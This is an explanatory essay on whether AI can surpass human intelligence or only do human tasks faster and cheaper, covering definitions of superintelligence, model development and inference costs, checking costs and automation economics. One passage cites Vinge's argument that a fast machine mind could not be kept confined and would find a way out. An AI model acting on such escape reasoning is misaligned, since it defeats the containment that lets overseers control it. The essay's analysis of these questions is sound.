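# Can AI exceed human intelligence, or only do human tasks faster and cheaper?

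## What does it mean for a machine to exceed human intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do work that people need to think to do. Since the 1960s, some writers have expected it to produce a superintelligence, an intellect far above any human one. Others expect machines to take over human tasks one at a time, because a system that is expensive to develop is cheap to copy and run. In 2026, both groups could cite the same machines as evidence.

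Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, concluded that year that people had invented machines smarter than themselves. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an algebra problem open for 87 years, and the mathematician Terence Tao had turned to AI for help in understanding the solution. Yet Smith noted that most people still drove to work, sat in front of a computer and collected a paycheck. Employment had not been greatly disrupted, and productivity was growing at a decent but unremarkable rate. He quoted the investor Clifford Sosin, who wrote that superintelligence had arrived and "turned out to be kind of incremental". As a test, Sosin suggested talking for an hour to Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, then to your ten smartest friends, and deciding which is smarter.

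Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reads the same events differently. After an AI system proved another mathematical conjecture, he wrote that the world was in the early stages of the singularity, which he defines as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. AI could meet this definition by producing results faster than people can absorb them, even if people could have found those results themselves given enough time. Clark and Sosin may therefore not disagree about the machines.

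### The substitution view

The simpler expectation, the substitution view, is that AI will do more and more human tasks faster and at lower cost without becoming a higher kind of intelligence. The argument for it has four premises.

1. Machines do tasks that people can already do.
2. The machines' advantage is speed and cost.
3. That advantage exists because a system costs a great deal to develop and very little per copy.
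4. No higher kind of intelligence follows.

The rival, qualitative view is that AI can solve problems that people could not solve in practice, no matter how many worked on them or for how long. The qualifier "in practice" is needed because a person with unlimited paper and patience could carry out by hand every step that a computer carries out. If the test were what people could do in principle, no machine could ever exceed human intelligence.

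One premise can be false while others are true. A single theorem that no human effort would have reached would disprove the first without changing the economics. The first three could all be true and the fourth still false, if enough fast, cheap copies added up to something better than any one of them. The premises therefore need different evidence. The record of what AI has done that people could not do bears on the first, and the prices of human and machine work bear on the second and third. The fourth depends on whether speed and numbers can make a better mind, how close human judgement already is to the best possible, and whether the fair comparison is with people alone or with people who use AI.

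None of the four indicates how much the world will change, or how quickly. In "Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That", Sosin expects an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, though not overnight, according to Sébastien's *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*. Smith argues in Noahpinion that machines could raise productivity enormously even if they never get far beyond us, because anyone with the money can build and run more data centres, whereas the supply of human minds depends on the fertility rate. Whether machines can think better than people is a separate question from whether cheap machine work will change the world gradually or abruptly, so a person can hold the substitution view and still expect an upheaval.

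### Ultraintelligence, superhumanity, superintelligence

The older literature mostly treated those two questions as one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition is strict because it covers all intellectual activities and every human being. Since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, the definition also implies that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

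Speed is not part of that definition, and Good did not think speed would be enough. In organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he describes machines as faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but people as better at imagination. He expected computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times the brain's, but still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to do a vast number of things in parallel.

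In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished between thinking faster and thinking better. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind about equal to a human one that runs much faster, and argued that nobody could keep such a machine confined. A prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly would, over some years of the prisoner's own time, find a way out. "Strong superhumanity" is more than a human-equivalent mind sped up. Vinge found it hard to say precisely what it would be like, and illustrated the difference with the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed. He did not define the strong form, and the qualitative view has had trouble overcoming this weakness since.

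Vinge cared mainly about the strong form. Decades earlier, the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of a coming "singularity" in human affairs, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, only very fast. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Noahpinion also quotes, describes something similar in 2026, with astonishing capabilities in a world "weirdly unchanged". Clark's singularity is closer to von Neumann's than to Vinge's.

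In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom (1998) gave "superintelligence" its usual meaning, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. Bostrom kept the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence, and showed how the weak kind could arrive without new ideas. If processors double in speed every eighteen months, a human-level AI running the same software will think twice as fast after the first upgrade and become a weak superintelligence a few doublings later.

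In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replaced the pair with three forms. The definitions here come from the entries *Speed superintelligence*, *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence* on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, an online discussion site. A speed superintelligence has the abilities of a typical human mind but works much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary from a reading group on the book, compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

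The substitution view allows for machines that work faster and produce more than people. It rules out only machines that produce better work, so it is compatible with stranger machines than it might seem. A passage from the book, reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), describes a software copy of a human brain running a million times faster than the original. A thousand years is nearly nine million hours, so the copy would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. This is consistent with the fourth premise, because people could have done the same work given a thousand years. The qualitative view requires problems that people would not have solved "however long" they tried.

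The qualitative view also differs slightly from quality superintelligence. A machine that could solve one class of problems beyond all human effort, but was mediocre at everything else, would prove the qualitative view right without being any form of superintelligence. The summary in *Superintelligence 5* describes quality superintelligence in similar terms, as the ability to do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, without necessarily being better or faster at the tasks humans can do.

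### Better than whom, and at what?

These definitions compare machines with different humans. Good had in mind the cleverest person alive. The EA Forum's entries on speed and quality use a typical mind, a much lower standard. Sosin's ten smartest friends fall somewhere between. A model can therefore meet one definition and fail another. Mark Pesce, in The Watershed's *Relative Superintelligence*, distinguishes systems that are superintelligent relative to a particular person or domain from one that is "superintelligent full stop", and holds that the second does not exist yet. Pesce adds that we lack the tools to know how near it is and may never have them.

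An organisation is a higher standard than any individual for some tasks and a lower one for others. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from the 1998 definition because, he argued, they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". *Are corporations superintelligent*, an introductory article on the AI risk website AISafety.info, covers both the strengths and the limits of companies. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because such work can be divided into pieces that fit one person each. No number of employees could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. The article also includes a guess that ten thousand average physicists would have failed to invent general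 relativity, as Einstein did. Nobody has tested this, but if it is right, differences in the quality of intelligence already exist among humans, and adding more people does not make up for them.

Collective superintelligence is measured against organisations, so an AI that outperforms every individual person may still fall short of it. Bostrom tied the threshold to the early twenty-first century, which means a system has to outperform the companies, governments and research fields of roughly our own time, by a wide margin and in many areas. If the baseline were the Pleistocene, present-day humanity might itself come close to qualifying.

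The last possible comparison is with people using tools. Vinge noted in 1993 that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, whom AI alone can hardly outperform.

A comparison must specify a range of tasks as well as which humans. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out that if superintelligence meant doing better than people at anything, a basic calculator would qualify for its arithmetic, and a dog for catching drug smugglers. This is why the definitions cover practically every field, or many very general domains. AI Myths used the example to argue that all existing AI was narrow, good at one task and useless at the next. That argument is much weaker against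 the models of 2026, since the same system may write software, prove theorems and discuss both. But the calculator still shows that a high score on one test isn't enough to establish superintelligence. It also fits the substitution view, since people could already do arithmetic and nobody took the calculator for a greater mind because it did the same work faster and at almost no cost.

### Intelligence, capability and power

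Intelligence also differs from capability and power. Intelligence is how well a system solves problems. Capability is what the system can do, which also depends on its tools, its data and the access people give it. Power is what it can change in the world, and a very intelligent system may have little of it, as a brilliant prisoner does.

In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) attributes humanity's dominant position to the ingenuity of our brains and says brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If so, machines with better brains than ours would change nearly everything.

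Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, partly because intelligence has no single scale. They think power is what matters for the effects of AI, and they point to human history. Modern humans differ very little in biology from their distant ancestors, but knowledge and technology have given them the power to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will likely keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that its power must increase too, since people can decide what a capable system may control.

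Both observations seem sound, and they explain different things. The human brain hardly changed over the period Narayanan and Kapoor consider, so it cannot explain why human power grew during that time. But the brain is the obvious explanation for why humans built the technology and chimpanzees did not. The historical point does show that power can grow a great deal while intelligence stays the same, so the substitution view does not imply that AI's effects will be small.

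Separating intelligence from power also makes 2026 less puzzling. AI disproved an old conjecture, which is evidence about its intelligence, but commutes did not change, which is evidence about its power. Teslo blames the gap on governance and other frictions, and Smith reports that others suspect diminishing returns to intelligence. Under either explanation, a machine could outthink mathematicians while daily life stayed much the same.

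### The price of a mind

The list so far leaves out cost, which is the important comparison for the substitution view. According to the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, "human-level AI" can mean a machine that does a task as well as a person at any price, or one that does it as well for the same price as a person. These have very different social consequences. Machines might even replace almost everyone while doing worse work, because they cost so much less.

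A model is the set of numbers an AI system has learned from data. Training is the computation that produces a model, and a developer pays for it once per model. Inference is the computation that runs the trained model, and it costs money at every use. A fixed cost, such as the cost of developing a model, stays the same however much a firm produces. A sunk cost is money a firm has already spent and cannot recover, so it should not affect later decisions. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, such as one more completed task.

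Cost was part of this debate by August 1962, when the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that a machine only as intelligent as a man would not be worth building, because human brains are easier to make by "the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary attainments would be "uneconomical", but argued that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. Both men seem to have had the price of a single machine in mind. If building a second machine costs as much as building the first, Good's reasoning holds, and only a machine more intelligent than people is worth the money.

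Once one AI has mastered a field, as Bostrom observed in 1998, later ones can load its program or learned weights and immediately perform at the same level, without repeating the training. A machine of ordinary ability can then pay for itself if enough copies share the fixed cost. So builders do not have to surpass human intelligence to make money, which is the substitution view's central economic claim. They may still have reason to try, because if Good was roughly right about the cost of going further, a firm that could already build the ordinary machine would find the better one well worth its price.

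## Why can machine work cost so much less than human work?

Once an AI model is trained, its developer can run many copies without training each one, which the research group Epoch AI calls "train-once-deploy-many". Human accountants, by contrast, must each spend years learning the trade, and each charges for every hour of work. Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of graphics processors, while a running copy needs only a few dozen. Because every copy uses the same training, a developer can justify spending far more on training a model than anyone could spend on educating a person.

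### Average cost

Let F be the cost of developing a model, Q the number of tasks it does over its lifetime, and c the marginal cost of one task. The total cost is F + cQ. Dividing by Q gives the cost of a typical task:

average cost = F/Q + c

As Q grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same. A similar formula holds for a person, whose education is also a fixed cost. But one person can do only so many tasks in a career, and an employer who needs more has to find another trained person. The cost per task of human work is therefore roughly the same for ten thousand tasks as for ten million.

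In an invented example, a model costs $1 billion to develop and $2 per task to run, while a person costs $50 per task. Over Q tasks, the machine's average cost is $1 billion/Q + $2, which equals $50 when Q is about 21 million. Below that volume, people are cheaper. The machine's average cost is $102 at 10 million tasks, $12 at 100 million, and $3 at one billion, of which development accounts for only $1. Further volume lowers the average very little, since it can never fall below $2.

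Suppose a harder kind of task needs $60 of inference. The machine's average cost is then F/Q + $60, which is more than the human cost of $50 at any volume, and would be even if the model were free. Only a fall in c or a rise in wages could make the machine cheaper than the human.

So machine work is cheap only when its marginal cost is below the human price and there are enough tasks to spread the development cost over. The second requirement favours general models. A trade with a few thousand tasks a year could never pay for its own billion-dollar model, but it can use one that programmers, lawyers and students have already paid for, because the development cost is spread over all their tasks.

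### What developers spend

Real development costs are well above $1 billion. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spent about $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts that the journalist Zitron (2026) published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Chinese news service 财联社 reported in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026) that about $19 billion of this went to research and development, and nearly $6 billion to sales, marketing and other expenses. The remaining $9 billion or so presumably went mostly to running models for customers. Research and development alone cost more than the company's revenue, which was about $13 billion.

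The company's net loss of almost $39 billion makes its business look worse than it was. About $30 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because investors' stakes had become more valuable. 财联社 put the loss at $8 billion without that charge and other non-cash items.

Research and development covers training, researchers' pay, and failed experiments. All of these costs belong in F, since a developer can't get the successful model without paying for the failures.

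F also recurs, because a company that wants to keep up with its rivals needs a new model every year or so, and each costs more than the last. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. The computing power used to train them grows fivefold a year, because a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year. In the invented example, a successor costing $3.5 billion would have to do 73 million tasks to break even with people, rather than 21 million.

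Spending plans for the coming years are larger still. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that its computing would cost around $600 billion, and by July it had raised its estimate to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company is on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

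Anthropic's accounts look healthier. It filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and by then its revenue had overtaken its computing costs, according to Parekh's (2026) newsletter post on the filing, *AI*. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of the year. It has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. At least one frontier developer can therefore cover its costs at 2026 volumes, but whether it can still do so when those commitments fall due depends on how much Q grows.

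### Sunk costs and prices

A low cost doesn't guarantee a low price. The price depends partly on competition, which works differently when most of the cost is sunk.

Suppose two companies have each spent $1 billion developing equally good models, and each can do a task for $2. If one charges $3, the other can take its customers by charging $2.90, the first can respond with $2.80, and so on. At $2.10, a company that does a billion tasks earns $100 million more than it spends on running the model, a tenth of what it spent on development. The investment was terrible, but closing would make the loss worse, because the company would give up the $100 million and still not get the $1 billion back. Since a sale at any price above c is better than no sale, competition can push prices close to c even if neither company ever recovers F.

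Long contracts for computing strengthen this effect. A developer that has already promised to pay for chips saves little by leaving them idle. If demand fell short, it could gain by selling work for less than the chips cost, as long as the price covered electricity and the other expenses it could avoid by not running them.

Economists worked this out for "information goods" such as encyclopaedias and software long before they applied it to AI. The standard account is Shapiro and Varian's *Information rules* (1999). In his lecture slides *The Information Economy*, Varian (1998) described information as expensive to produce and cheap to reproduce, with development costs that are "not only fixed, but sunk".

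The encyclopaedia business is a harsh example, described in *Pricing Information* (1998), a set of slides from the same course. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had two hundred years of work behind it and sold for $1,600 a set. In 1992 Microsoft bought a rival, Funk & Wagnalls, and turned it into a digital encyclopaedia called Encarta. Britannica's sales fell by 83% between 1990 and 1996. Its online subscription fell from $2,000 a year to $120, and its CD from $200 to between $70 and $125. The two centuries of work were a sunk cost, so they did not keep the price up.

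A market for goods that anyone can copy almost for free can't stay perfectly competitive for long. In an ordinary market, firms survive when competition drives the price down to marginal cost. For these goods, Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1997) argued in *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Information Goods* that setting the price equal to marginal cost isn't sensible. *Bundling Information Goods* describes the dilemma that a price of zero would give everyone access but would neither pay for development nor reward innovation. Varian lists the market structures that arise instead, including monopoly, a single firm with the lowest costs, and firms that sell noticeably different products.

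AI developers face the same problem each time they plan a new model. If the next model will cost $3.5 billion and the current one does a billion tasks, the price per task has to be at least $5.50, which covers $2 for inference and $3.50 for the successor. A company that charged $2.10 would still have customers, but it would have no new model to offer them when a rival released a better one. Anthropic's filing contains a similar worry. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to improve AI.

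Even $5.50 is only about a ninth of the person's $50, so a seller without close rivals could charge far more than it needs to. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models an economy that buys its AI from a foreign monopolist with high up-front costs and low costs per use. The monopolist typically sets its fee at the highest level at which firms will still adopt the technology. In the invented example, it would charge just under $50, so the machine would replace the person and almost all of the saving would go to the seller. The substitution view requires only that the machine's cost be low, but whether customers benefit depends on how many companies can offer the same quality.

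### Is the marginal cost near zero?

Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, but each copy occupies expensive chips for as long as it runs. AI therefore doesn't have the near-zero marginal cost of software, though people often say it does. Varian listed the absence of significant capacity constraints as a feature of information goods, but AI does have such constraints. Supplying an encyclopaedia on CD to ten million more people takes only ten million more discs, but serving that many more users of an AI model takes more data centres. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI agrees with him that having more users lowers the training cost per user but not the inference cost per user.

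How close c is to zero depends on the task. Companies charge for AI by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. *Is that AI agent worth it?*, in McKinsey Quarterly, quotes figures that put the price of a million tokens at 7 cents by the end of 2024 for a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. At that price, a thousand-token answer costs less than a hundredth of a cent, so "near zero" is a fair description.

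The best models cost a dollar or more per task on harder work. The cloud-computing firm DoiT reports that in mid-2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task on its main set of tests of $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $2.03 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. The invented $2 is therefore realistic for a test question, though many real jobs are longer.

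The longest jobs go to agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. An agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. Most of these were tokens the model read rather than wrote. At every step, the agent feeds the whole history of its work back into the model, so the model rereads the same material many times during a long task.

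The marginal cost of an agent is also hard to predict, because a customer may know the price per token but not how many tokens a job will take. On the same problem, an agent's most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as its cheapest, and some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others. Bai and colleagues found that spending more did not reliably improve the work. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, and in the expensive runs the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Models used more tokens on problems that all of them failed than on problems that all of them solved, probably because they have no reliable way to detect that they can't solve a problem and stop. The models also underestimated their own token use when they predicted it in advance.

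### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen fast, although estimates of the rate differ by orders of magnitude. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that reached fixed scores on six tests. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, on doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. For other scores, the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, and the steepest falls were too recent to know whether they would last.

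Prices per token can mislead, because one model may need many more tokens than another to solve the same problem. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates based on the cost of a correct answer. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems, but only 3.2-fold a year on a harder set from a competition for strong American school pupils.

Epoch AI's reply to Ord estimates that costs fall roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. For example, in April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. By December a newer model needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell by less, about threefold in eight months. The savings came from better chips, from models that reason more concisely, and from small models that developers train to imitate large ones. Epoch AI warns that these small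 models do better on tests than in general use, so the measured fall in cost would overstate the real one.

List prices have fallen more slowly than that. Using prices from 2020 to 2026, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found a roughly 600-fold fall overall. Cheap models took 1.1 years to halve in price and mid-range models took 1.55 years. One likely reason for the gap is that buyers got part of the progress as better models rather than lower prices. A mid-range model in 2026 costs somewhat less than its predecessor and can do much more.

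Prices can rise for the most advanced models. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for GPT-6 Astra, two and a half times its current price for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. The newer model uses fewer tokens to get similar results on general tests, but the savings don't offset the higher price.

Customers' bills have risen too. McKinsey Quarterly reports that large companies tripled their spending on language models in the year to the end of 2025, and that 93% of respondents to one McKinsey survey had exceeded their AI budgets. The old tasks became cheaper, but companies moved on to new tasks that use far more tokens.

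For the invented task that needs $60 of inference, the trend in costs matters more than the volume. A year later, the task would cost $12 if costs fell fivefold, or $6 if they fell tenfold. The machine would go from more expensive than the person to much cheaper, even with no extra customers. Epoch AI illustrates the trend with a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it, $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. If the trend holds, a high price at launch mostly delays replacement by a year or two. It may not hold, because models below some size probably can't do demanding work, however well developers train them.

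### Agents and people on the same work

Testing the third premise requires comparing what a machine and a human cost for the same finished task. Ord attempted this comparison in December 2025, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length to get an hourly cost for each model.

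A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Near the limit of their abilities, the models cost much more. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and about $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. The o3 model reached $350 an hour, almost three times the engineer's rate, for work it got wrong half the time. From the pattern across models, Ord tentatively concluded that hourly costs at the frontier are rising, so practical use will increasingly lag behind what the time horizons suggest.

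The highest figures are probably too high. Ord points out that METR had only estimated prices for the OpenAI models. Also, a budget large enough to give a model a two-hour horizon has to cover the longer tasks that the model sometimes solves, so dividing that budget by two hours overstates the cost of an ordinary two-hour task. These objections don't change the shape of the curve. Cost rises in proportion to the length of the task for people, while for each model it is very low up to a point and then climbs steeply.

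METR (2026) found the same pattern in a different kind of work. It proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent achieve equal progress. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, so easy improvements were scarce. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that cutting the time by another 1% took about 16 hours of work, or very roughly $2,500.

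METR then let agents spend more than $10,000 on the problem in each of six runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when measured again. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human work on the whole contest. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went to experiments rather than the AI itself.

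An agent that beats people on a budget of $1,000 would not necessarily beat them on $10,000 by running ten times. METR compares the problem to picking apples. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement picks the apples within its reach quickly and cheaply, but more copies of it then search the same bare branches, while people can still reach higher ones. Falling prices would make the same improvements cheaper to find, but only a more capable agent could find others. The models METR tested were already out of date when the result appeared in July 2026, and The Decoder notes that Claude Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends than its predecessor. The low horizons are therefore better evidence of the kind of limit agents run into than of where that limit lies at the end of 2026.

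### The cost of checking

So far the calculations have treated every output as good. In practice someone has to find out which outputs are good and discard the rest. Suppose each attempt costs c to make and s to check, and passes the check with probability p. If attempts succeed or fail independently, an accepted result takes 1/p attempts on average, and every attempt costs c + s. So

cost of an accepted result = (c + s)/p

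With c = $2, s = $10 and p = 0.8, the cost is $12/0.8 = $15. That is far below the person's $50, but seven and a half times the $2 cost of inference alone. Checking accounts for $12.50 of the $15, so halving the cost of checking would reduce the total to $8.75, while halving the price of inference would reduce it only to $13.75.

OpenAI researchers made this calculation for real work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations for typical tasks, such as a legal brief or an engineering design. Other experts compared unlabeled work from AI models and a professional. The professional took almost seven hours per task on average, worth $361 at typical wages, while an expert took nearly two hours, worth $86, to judge a model's attempt.

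GPT-5 produced an attempt for less than a dollar, 474 times cheaper than the professional, but experts preferred its work to the human version only 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what a firm would save under two policies. Under the first, an expert checks one attempt and does the task personally if it isn't good enough. Under the second, which the formula above describes, the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough.

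| Model | Preferred to human work | Times cheaper, no checking | Times cheaper, one attempt | Times cheaper, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o was by far the cheapest model to run, but it was also the only one with a figure below 1, which means that using it would have cost the firm more than not using it. For GPT-5, the formula gives about $87/0.39, or roughly $222 per accepted task. Free inference would have lowered that only to about $220, while an 80% pass rate, with the same checking, would have lowered it to about $108, less than a third of the professional's price.

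This calculation probably understates the savings in two ways. The test counted an attempt as a success only if the expert preferred it to the human version, and experts most often rated GPT-5's failures as acceptable but not as good. Employers also check people's work, and Patwardhan and colleagues left out that cost. If the person in the invented example needed the same $10 check and passed 95% of the time, an accepted human result would cost about $63, not $50. On the other hand, the calculation also leaves out the damage done when a catastrophic failure gets past the check. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

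The formula also assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one any less likely to succeed. But an agent that can't do a particular task will fail every time, and a firm that kept trying would pay for attempts forever. A sensible firm gives up after a few attempts and hands the task to a person, so the cost of machine work still includes some human wages.

How much a machine saves therefore depends heavily on how hard its work is to check. If each check costs $10, the machine in the example has to pass more than 24% of the time to cost less than the person's $50. When a computer can do the checking, as with automatic software tests or programs that verify each step of a mathematical proof, the checking cost s may be close to zero. A machine that costs $2 per attempt could then fail nineteen times out of twenty and still deliver an accepted result for an average of $40.

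## How does cheaper machine work replace human work, and what slows it?

A firm usually chooses between a machine and a worker for one kind of work, such as answering complaints or drafting contracts, rather than for a whole job. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built their task model of automation around this choice. In the model, a job is a set of tasks, and a firm automates a task when the machine's cost per unit of output falls below the worker's.

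### When a firm automates a task

Suppose a worker costs w per hour and completes a units of work in that time, while a machine costs r per hour and completes b units. The firm automates the task if

r/b < w/a

The machine can be worse than the worker and still meet this condition. If it costs a tenth as much per hour, it only has to do a little more than a tenth as much work in that time.

A company may also replace a worker with a machine that does the job less well. Suppose a person costs $5 per customer question and fails to solve the problem 5% of the time, while a machine costs 50 cents and fails 30% of the time. If each failure costs the company $10 in refunds and lost business, the full cost per question is $5 + 0.05 × $10 = $5.50 for the person and $0.50 + 0.30 × $10 = $3.50 for the machine. The machine saves $2 per question despite failing six times as often. The person becomes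 cheaper only when a failure costs more than $18.

A company deciding whether to automate a task counts only the failures it pays for. It doesn't count the afternoon a customer wastes on a wrong answer, so it may automate the task even when its customers lose more than it saves. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger warned Canadian legislators that AI doesn't have to do a job better if it is much cheaper, and that less competent machines might replace competent people on a large scale.

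Acemoglu and Restrepo call workers' loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect. Automation also has a productivity effect, which raises demand for workers. When costs fall, a firm can charge less and sell more, so it needs more people for the tasks the machine can't do. Customers also spend some of their savings elsewhere, which creates work at other firms. Finally, technology creates new tasks for people. AI has already created the task of testing AI systems, and Arvind Narayanan argued in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that people's effort is shifting from building these systems to evaluating them.

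Workers can fare worst when the machine is only slightly cheaper than they are. If a failure in the example costs $17, the machine saves the company just 25 cents per question. The workers still lose the task, but prices barely fall, so there is little new demand to offset the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. A far cheaper machine would displace the same workers but create much more work elsewhere.

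### Why replacing tasks need not replace jobs

Software engineering is a good place to test the model, because engineers adopted AI early and few regulations slowed them. Narayanan divides the work into deciding, executing and delivering. Deciding means finding out what customers need and specifying what to build. Executing means writing and debugging code. Delivering includes testing, integrating and maintaining the code, and understanding it well enough to be accountable for it. AI has greatly sped up executing, which Narayanan estimates was about one third of the original work.

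Consider a project that takes 30 days, ten of them spent executing. If AI makes executing ten times faster, those ten days become one and the project takes 21 days, which is 1.43 times faster. If executing becomes instant, the project still takes 20 days, only 1.5 times faster. Deciding and delivering have become the bottleneck, the part that limits the whole process however fast the rest becomes. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s,

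overall speed-up = 1/(1 − f + f/s)

The result depends heavily on f, and one third is a rough figure. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) cites a 2019 review in which coding took between 9% and 61% of developers' time, depending on the study.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.09 | 1.10 |
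| One third | 1.43 | 1.50 |
| 61% | 2.22 | 2.56 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 |

Data from the code-sharing site GitHub suggest that one third is about right. Narayanan and Kapoor report that, across 100,000 developers, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. If eight times the code means that executing became eight times faster, the formula gives a share of about 26%. This check is rough because AI may write longer code for the same job, and releases differ in size.

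When projects take less work, the number of engineers needed depends on how much more software customers order. If 21 days of work now produce what used to take 30, the same amount of software needs 30% fewer engineers. But if lower prices lead customers to order 43% more software, the number of engineers stays the same, and if they order more than that, it grows. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large growth, because the amount of software in the world has already grown about a millionfold with no sign of a limit. Their counterexample is farming, where mechanisation destroyed most jobs because people can eat only so much.

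Cash machines similarly took over one of bank tellers' tasks but also made branches cheaper to open. Narayanan says that teller employment grew because the new branches still needed people for everything else. Full automation of an occupation has been rare. Of 270 jobs in the 1950 US census, only elevator operator later disappeared because a machine did the same work. Many others, such as telegraph operator, disappeared because new technology made the service unnecessary.

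### Accuracy and reliability

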